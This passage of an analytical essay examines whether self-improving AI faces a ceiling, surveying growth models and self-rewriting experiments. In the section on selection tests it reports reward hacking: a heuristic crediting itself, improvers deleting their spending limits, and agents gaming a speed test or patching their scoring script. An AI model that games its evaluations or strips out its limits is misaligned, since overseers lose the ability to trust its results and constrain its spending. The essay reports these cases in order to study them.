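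The third premise of the no-ceiling argument, that improvements follow one another without a break, does not help to distinguish these cases. Neither does mathematical continuity, which means that a curve has no jumps. The logistic curve is smooth and never stops rising, but it stays below K. A webmind that improved only in sudden leaps years apart might have no ceiling.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

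In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies the assumption that would keep the gains from shrinking. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. According to the thesis, this machine's capacity to design intelligence is at least 10% greater than theirs. It can therefore build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1^n, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. This growth is exponential in the number of generations, but the thesis alone does not determine how long a generation takes.

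Chalmers sees several ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have little to do with design ability. A webmind could become much better at predicting markets, for example, without becoming any better at inventing learning methods. The returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, no generation would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. If the gains were instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, there would be no ceiling. But growth would be hard to distinguish from a plateau in practice, because intelligence would take about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold.

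The thesis would also fail if intelligence had an upper limit, because a machine at the limit could not build a better one. It therefore can't be used as evidence against a ceiling, since claiming that it holds for every possible machine already assumes that no machine is at the limit.

Chalmers says that one might reasonably doubt that the thesis holds "all the way to infinity", and he expects the laws of physics to impose limits. His conclusion that machines could become far more intelligent than people requires the thesis to hold only over a limited range, such as 100 steps. In defence of the thesis, he argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just at the upper limit of intelligence. He also compares Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of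 importance.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly. The objection is fair because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, so his success is little evidence of what the 40th machine in a series of increasingly capable designers could achieve. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while the intelligence of computers appears to have risen much less. This is evidence of diminishing returns to hardware, which can slow the growth of intelligence without capping it.

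Chalmers concedes that a thesis about growth that is true on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly be false on some other. On a logarithmic scale, for example, repeated gains of 10% become equal steps, each a smaller percentage increase than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical observations would count against it. This would make claims about the speed of growth easier to test, but it could not settle whether there is a ceiling, because the observations cover only the levels that systems have already reached.

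### Solomonoff's infinity point

Some models predict faster-than-exponential growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. Solomonoff gave an early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined AI systems as capable as human computer scientists and asked what would happen if they helped make computers cheaper.

Let N be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, with N = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI. Solomonoff has two equations:

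dN/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × N

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R. Once N is large, the N² term dominates, and growth behaves like the case p = 2.

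In Solomonoff's main example, machines equal to the entire human community cost $100 million at the start, and spending is $10 million a year. N becomes infinite after about 11 years, at what he called the "infinity point". Spending ten times as much shortens this to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to between 21 and 22 years.

The equations become unrealistic near the infinity point because they allow no time to design a chip, build a factory or install a machine. This omission hardly matters when the price of computing halves every four years. But in the main example, N reaches 10 about 14 months before the infinity point, 100 about six weeks before, and 1,000 about four days before. The price has to halve every two weeks when N is 100, and every day and a half when N is 1,000.

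Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He also identified the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Progress had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and the expectation that more would be discovered rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

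A predicted infinity is therefore best read as a date by which the model must have failed. Before that date, the equation gives values larger than any real stock of machines could reach, so some factor it omits must become important first. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares this with theories of gravity, which are useful even though they produce infinities where they no longer apply. He also describes a curve that several researchers had fitted to world population, which reached infinity on a finite date. The fit was good until about 1970, when growth began to fall below the curve.

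The failure of such a model does not show that there is a level ceiling, because growth may continue without limit at a slower pace. Ord shows how easily this can happen once each round of improvement takes time. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. Over five rounds, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If improvement were continuous, with p = 2 and c = 1, intelligence would be infinite at time 1. If each round takes one unit of time, intelligence is still finite after any number of rounds.

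To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds of improvement have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. In a simple version of Solomonoff's idea, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real delays can shrink towards zero, because training a model or making a chip will always take some minimum time.

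Ord considers a different course more plausible, in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a higher rate, and later it levels off. The minimum length of a round is a rate ceiling. Growth finally levels off because of a level ceiling, which Ord adds to the model separately, and no one could tell how high it was from measurements of the earlier phases.

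## What happens when programs rewrite themselves

Programs that rewrite themselves usually work in rounds. In one round, a coding program might read the records of tasks it failed and find that its editing tool can only replace whole files. It then writes a tool that changes single lines and tests the new version of itself on a set of problems. Later rounds build on the new version if it does well; otherwise, the system usually discards it. Over many rounds, researchers can measure whether the gains grow, hold steady or shrink, which was an assumption in the growth equations.

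A modern AI system has several layers that such a loop could rewrite. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of the system's knowledge. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The loop could also change the training method that produces the weights and the design of the chips that everything runs on.

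A loop that rewrites only one layer is still limited by the others. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes 20 independent attempts and can recognise a right answer raises the chance of success to 64%. But if the model's chance on each attempt is zero, making more attempts won't help.

### Eurisko and the Self-Taught Optimizer

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early self-rewriting program, Eurisko, around 1980. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same format as its other knowledge, so heuristics could rewrite one another. Eurisko's fleet designs won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, and again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat guided the program closely and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

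Eurisko gave each heuristic a rating that rose when the heuristic contributed to a discovery. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of those credited with other valuable discoveries. The program's progress eventually stalled. Lenat concluded that it lacked common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand.

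Language models later supplied much of the general knowledge that Eurisko lacked. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of any piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for a separate task, which was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten binary digits when some of the examples were wrong.

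With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds, although scores in individual runs sometimes fell. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improver worse. A program evidently needs some level of skill before editing itself does more good than harm, which supports Goertzel's decision to put self-modification late in his plan.

The GPT-4 improver also did better on new problems. After four rounds, it scored 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it gained only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-4 itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call the result full recursive self-improvement.

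### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer loop. They named it partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. No one can find such a proof for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Over 80 iterations, it builds an archive of every agent that can still edit code. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent then attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.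 The underlying language models stay fixed.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were mostly sensible engineering. Agents learned to edit parts of files, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt.

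Two comparison runs help explain the gains. In the first, the original agent wrote all the modifications instead of handing that work to improved agents. Progress came early and soon tapered off. In the second, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one bad rewrite made later progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. The first comparison is good evidence for the weaker meaning of the Webmind argument's second premise, that a better program is also better at improving programs.

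The curve gives no evidence for the stronger meaning, that gains keep pace as the work gets harder. The best score on SWE-bench rose in steps by 30 points over 80 iterations, an average of less than 0.4 points per new agent. In the best agent's line of descent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but later agents in the line beat all their predecessors. The best score was still rising in the last third of the run. The run stopped because it had completed its planned 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost a great deal in model fees. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

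The winning scaffold scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it evolved with. It scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The scaffold helped all three models, but the scores they reached depended heavily on the model itself, which the loop could not change.

### Rewriting the weights and the hardware

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) formalizes this dependence in a short proof about a loop that rewrites the scaffold around frozen weights, with quality measured on a scale that ends at 1. Because the scale is bounded, gains that continue forever must shrink towards zero. The best score any scaffold could get from those weights may be well below 1, and only new weights or a new architecture can raise it. The proof is sound, but it does not show how far a particular system is from that best score, so a loop that plateaus may not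 have reached it.

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) let the loop change the weights as well. A supervising model rewrites the scaffold around a smaller model until progress stalls, then chooses a training method and retrains the smaller model on the task. They tried this on three tasks.

| Task | First version | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with weight changes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
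| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running a routine for protein prediction (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Gains from scaffold changes levelled off on all three tasks, and retraining then brought further gains. In the legal task, however, training rewarded programs for accuracy on the same test cases used for the final score, so 70.1% probably overstates the system's accuracy on new cases. In the gene task, retraining produced two extra lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A scaffold rewrite could have included those lines too, so the gains from scaffold changes levelled off there because the system failed to find a better scaffold that was available.

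SIA's supervising model did not change, so improving the smaller model's weights did not make the supervisor any better at the next round of improvement. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, comes closer to improving the model that makes the improvements. It keeps a database of programs, asks Google's Gemini models to modify the promising ones, and scores the results automatically. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it on a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a way of dividing up the work that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

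A gain of 1% compounds slowly. If each round cut training time by 1% from the round before, halving it would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues say one round of feedback takes "on the order of months", and at three months each, 69 rounds would take about 17 years.

This kernel also could not keep producing gains of that size for long. If making it 23% faster saved 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. Even a kernel that ran instantly could not save more than that. To keep improving its own training, AlphaEvolve has to find savings in one part of the process after another, and no part can save more than the time it now takes. Shorter training also does not automatically produce a better model, although Google could use the saved time for more training.

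AlphaEvolve may speed up the loop more by saving engineers' time. It took days to do work on the kernel that had taken experts months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports similar savings on cache policies, the rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory. It also reports that engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve in designing Google's AI chips, and that the next generation includes one of its circuits, but it gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. These uses could shorten each round considerably, but people still choose the problems, and better code cannot remove the time it takes to manufacture a chip.

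### Whether the improver improves

Self-rewriting can accelerate only if improved programs are better at producing improvements. Two groups tested this directly in 2026.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the system could rewrite. The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, where its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did much better than the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine at two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot.

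They then froze the improving procedures that had evolved on those two tasks and gave each 50 iterations to build a program that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the original procedure gained nothing. Transferring the improving procedure without the programs it had produced gave almost the same result, 0.62. The system had become better at improving programs, and this skill carried over to a new subject.

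Some of the gain, though, came from fixing a formatting error that had given the first grading program a score of zero. Further progress was also slow. When the procedures could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations, the median score was 0.64, barely above the result after 50 iterations with a frozen procedure. Systems that started from scratch reached 0.61 in 200 iterations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Higher scores were possible on this task, because a run that began with a human-designed grader reached 0.70. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

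In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE² for eight days. In this system, one agent rewrites the scaffold of another, which then works on AI research tasks, such as training a model, within a fixed budget. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data hidden from the rewritten agent. It kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

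Improvements became rarer over time. Two of the seven came within the first six steps, and the other five took until step 85. Later versions were also not better at everything. The agent from step 47 did better than the agent from step 85 on two of four outside benchmarks, including one for weather forecasting.

In this run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never rewrote others. Srikanth and colleagues tested that in what they called an ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and ran 50 more steps, with either that agent or the engineers' agent doing the rewriting. After three runs of each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but three runs were too few to show a real difference.

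Both averages were also very close to the main run's 0.778. This may be because the limit lay outside the rewriting agent, in the fixed model that powered the agents under test or in the tasks themselves. The ignition test gives no clear sign that the exponent p in the growth equation is above 0, let alone that it equals 1, as exponential growth requires.

Changing the search method can still end a plateau. *Organon* (2026) follows an agent that revises how it searches for better programs. On one mathematical problem, the record stood for 41 attempts, until the agent began showing the source code of the strongest other candidates to the workers that propose new ones. On another, it stood for 35 attempts, until the agent adjusted how much computing time each new attempt received. These examples suggest the search had stalled before reaching a ceiling. They do not prove that the revisions caused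 the progress, since a better candidate might have turned up anyway.

*Organon* also reports seven runs in which all the progress followed the first self-modification. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because across all the runs the first modification typically came after only four attempts, so the original search had hardly any time to succeed.

### What the test can select

All these loops use a test to decide which changes to keep, so they cannot select for differences the test does not detect. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested most working agents on 60 tasks and the most promising ones on 200. For an agent that solves half of all such tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. Comparing agents on the same tasks reduces this error but does not remove it. A one-point improvement could therefore easily go undetected,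 and a harmful rewrite could raise the score.

Halving the error in a test score takes four times as many tasks, so reducing it to half a point would take 10,000 tasks. If gains shrink as a program improves, each one takes more tasks to detect, and a loop with a fixed amount of testing will eventually choose rewrites mostly by luck. Progress would then level off because the test couldn't reliably detect small improvements, even if many remained. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single rewrite accepted by mistake can also misdirect the search, because later rounds build on it.

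Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used for selection, its score rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark it gained only 16.5 points. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the difference probably comes mainly from selecting on those 50 tasks.

A test can also measure the wrong ability, since an agent that writes good code may not be especially good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore scores each agent on its whole line of descendants. This score better reflects the ability that recursive self-improvement needs, but the system has to create and test those descendants before it can judge the agent.

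Loops also learn to satisfy the test without achieving its purpose, as Eurisko's name-adding heuristic did. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote their spending limits into the improver's instructions, but later versions deleted them, so the researchers had to move the limits into a part of the system that the improver could not edit. For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues measured such reward hacking on a task the loop had not used for selection. Agents wrote routines to run fast in an isolated speed test, and the researchers checked whether the routines still helped when training a real model. The first agent gamed the speed test in 55% of cases, and the final one still did so in 32%. The hidden scores may have reduced the gaming by favouring agents whose results held up on new data.

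If a system could rewrite its own test, it could fix a poor one, but it could also raise its score by making the test easier. Something close to this happened in AIDE². A scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but it could raise the agent's score without making the agent better at research. In the main experiments in Hyperagents, the system could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. This made the results easier to trust, but it also meant that people had decided in advance what counted as an improvement.

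AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a computer can score automatically. Goertzel's aim is for Webmind to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and many of those goals can't be scored so quickly. A webmind trying to get better at running a company or treating a disease would often have to wait for results from the outside world. Even simulated physical work is slow to test. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), coding agents ran continuously for several weeks to complete 123 rounds of improvement to a simulated robot whose task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

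## Whether returns to AI research outrun diminishing gains

A self-rewriting program usually changes only one or two layers of itself. AI research as a whole covers every layer, and people have done it for decades, so there are records of how much effort the gains took. Economists have a standard model for such records. It gives an exact condition under which progress would speed up rather than slow down if AI took over the research.

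### The research model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the model to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. For AI software it takes this form:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the capability a program or training method gets from a fixed amount of computing. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the pace.

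The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they are only 52% faster, because some of them try the same things and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency cuts its growth rate by 29%, unless research effort rises to compensate.

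Software efficiency (A) grows at a steady exponential rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, where R is research effort. Each doubling of research effort then doubles software efficiency λ/β times. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples software efficiency. If r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by only 41%.

As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring, because better software does not create more human researchers. Even with a fixed staff, software efficiency would grow forever in this model. If β is 0.5, it would grow roughly as the square of time.

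Now suppose AI does all the research. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Putting R = A into the equation gives a growth rate of θ × A^(λ − β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer. These cases have exponents of 1.1 and 0.85 in the general growth equation. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

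| Doublings | Growth in software efficiency | Years if r = 1.2 | Years if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 17 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 11 | 64 |
| 40 | about a trillion-fold | 14 | 575 |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and software efficiency becomes infinite just before year 15. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop. As with the general growth equation, no positive values of λ and β stop progress. The value of r therefore determines whether a webmind's gains keep pace with the growing difficulty of the work, but not whether there is a level ceiling.

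### What the records show

The best-known estimates come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. For the United States as a whole, they measured A by total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men.

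Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Over the whole period, research effort rose nearly 30-fold while productivity rose about 2.5-fold. Dividing the productivity growth rate by the research growth rate gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gave about 0.32.

If AI research had returns that low, AI researchers could not sustain anything close to the initial pace of progress. With r = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, each doubling would take 2.6 times as long as the last. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take about 10,000 years, which would be a plateau in practice.

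Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for random fluctuations in productivity, and got an r of about 0.25. But when they refitted the model to 100 simulated variations of the data, six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. The data could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise so steadily together that 66 years of records carry about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent data points. The low value of r is fairly precise only if one already assumes that this measure of research drives productivity.

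Estimates for software are higher. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of computer vision models, which recognize what is in an image, doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. The difference between 0.3 and 1.4 matters because the threshold for acceleration lies between them.

Any such estimate depends heavily on who is counted as a researcher. Suppose the efficiency of a chess program doubles every year. If the number of people working on that program also doubles every year, r is 1, but if the count includes everyone working on game-playing programs and doubles only every three years, r is 3. Erdil and colleagues see a case for either count. They also warn that researchers have had increasing compute for experiments, so crediting people with all the progress can overstate what adding researchers without more compute would achieve.

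Software progress can also come in jumps. Erdil and colleagues examined the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, counting each gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Its efficiency rose gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A single value of r averages over such jumps and can't be used to predict them.

Some software progress comes from better data rather than better code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the publicly known methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in doublings of efficiency, about two thirds of the progress came from data. The experiment was small, and the largest AI developers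 may have unpublished methods that are better. But if the proportion is similar for them, a webmind that improved only its own algorithms would be working on the smaller source of past gains.

### A limit added to the model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, combines an estimate of r with an estimate of how far software can improve. It builds on work published earlier in 2025, in which Eth and Davidson argued that progress could accelerate once AI fully automates AI research. Forethought imagines an AI developer that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute stays the same. This would give the developer 900 times as much research labour, but Forethought expects software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median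 of 8, partly because the AI systems would have to share the same computers.

To find out whether progress would then accelerate, Forethought started from the computer vision estimate and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Scaffolds and other changes made after the main training improve too | 4 |
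| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines arrive for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are informed guesses. For the first adjustment, Forethought assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. It bases this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If it were worth only one doubling, the same adjustments would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes almost every position in the debate, and it puts the probability that r is above 1 at about 60%.

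In Forethought's central case, the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, rather than 7%, because extra AI labour helps less when compute is fixed. If nothing limited this acceleration and r stayed at 1.2, software efficiency would become infinite within a year.

Forethought therefore adds a ceiling. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the limit, where no further improvement is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows for the rest. Forethought acknowledges that returns could instead collapse far from the limit, or hold steady until software was within a factor of ten of it.

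No program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading human expert, so there must be some limit to what software can get from a given machine. This is a good argument that a networked AI system has a fixed ceiling if its hardware never changes. It does not establish a ceiling for a system that can keep adding computers, since the same efficient software would achieve more on a larger network.

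Forethought estimates where the limit lies by first comparing AI with the human brain. Training the first AI system able to automate AI research might take 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, Forethought concludes that AI could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matched human learning.

It then lists ways to do better than the brain:

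| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of learning devoted to relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
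| Direct communication between minds | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between about 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between the first system and the brain brings the range to 10^6 to 10^16. At recent rates, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

This is one of the few numerical estimates of a ceiling, and its range spans a factor of ten billion. Nobody has observed a gain close to the lower end of that range. The largest documented gain that Forethought cites is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model equal to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The list also contains only improvements that people have already thought of, so a webmind might find others. The estimate gives some reason to think that software could improve far beyond human ability, but it provides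 little evidence about where that improvement would stop.

Under these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Others expect the process to end much sooner. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett (2025) as doubting that it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

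### Thorstad's doubts and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also criticised Chalmers's proportionality thesis, thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict long periods of accelerating growth. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, which the work of Bloom and colleagues supports. If many fields have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, it would be surprising for AI research to be an exception for long.

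The best answer is that better AI software adds to the number of AI researchers, whereas a better drug, for example, does not add to the number of chemists. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress accelerates, as happens when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. This also weakens Thorstad's point that computers' intelligence has grown less than their transistor counts might suggest. Forethought's feedback loop depends on AI doing more research, whether or not its intelligence rises in proportion to its hardware.

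This answer works only if r is above 1. Thorstad is right if AI research has returns like those of the whole economy, and the evidence from computer vision is too limited to rule that out. But his argument is a case against fast growth rather than for an upper limit, because ideas can keep getting harder to find without ever running out.

Yudkowsky frames the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies away. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

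The growth rate of the neutron count depended on delays as well as on k. A small fraction of the neutrons came from slowly decaying fragments, and without them k would have been just under 1. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, two webminds with the same returns could grow at very different speeds if one had to wait months to train each new version.

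The comparison can mislead, though, by suggesting that low returns put a ceiling on a webmind's level. A neutron is used up when it splits an atom, so if k is 0.9, a single neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total never exceeds 10. A webmind still exists after it makes an improvement and can look for the next one, which is why progress in the research model continues when r is 0.8.

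Yudkowsky himself sets out the opposing arguments. According to what he calls the "intelligence fizzle", most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work w then gains only log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon stops rising. For a million units of work, with base-10 logarithms, the first result is 6 and the second is 6.000003.

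This sequence converges because the AI starts with one large investment and adds only tiny amounts to it. An AI that kept working would reach 7 after ten million units, 8 after a hundred million, and eventually any level. The fizzle is therefore a strong argument that improvement could become too slow to matter, but it does not establish a ceiling on the level an AI can reach either.

Yudkowsky's reply draws on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more evolution. People also invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to make itself larger and faster. He calls his own summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified",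 and evolution shows only that improvements up to the human level could be found with a reasonable amount of searching, while the next ones could be much harder to find.

A third position, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, is that AI would speed up growth gradually. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. One AI would be a small addition to billions of people. This is a good reason to doubt that a single early webmind would race ahead of everyone else, but it is less persuasive for a large number of webminds that together do more research than people do.

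### The pace of AI research in 2026

AI now does enough of the work at the leading companies that people can look for the feedback directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

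In a July item in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code means coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The gains are larger on narrow tasks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result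 did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to work on is still harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A second Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. The increase shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', since every case was one in which a person had chosen badly.

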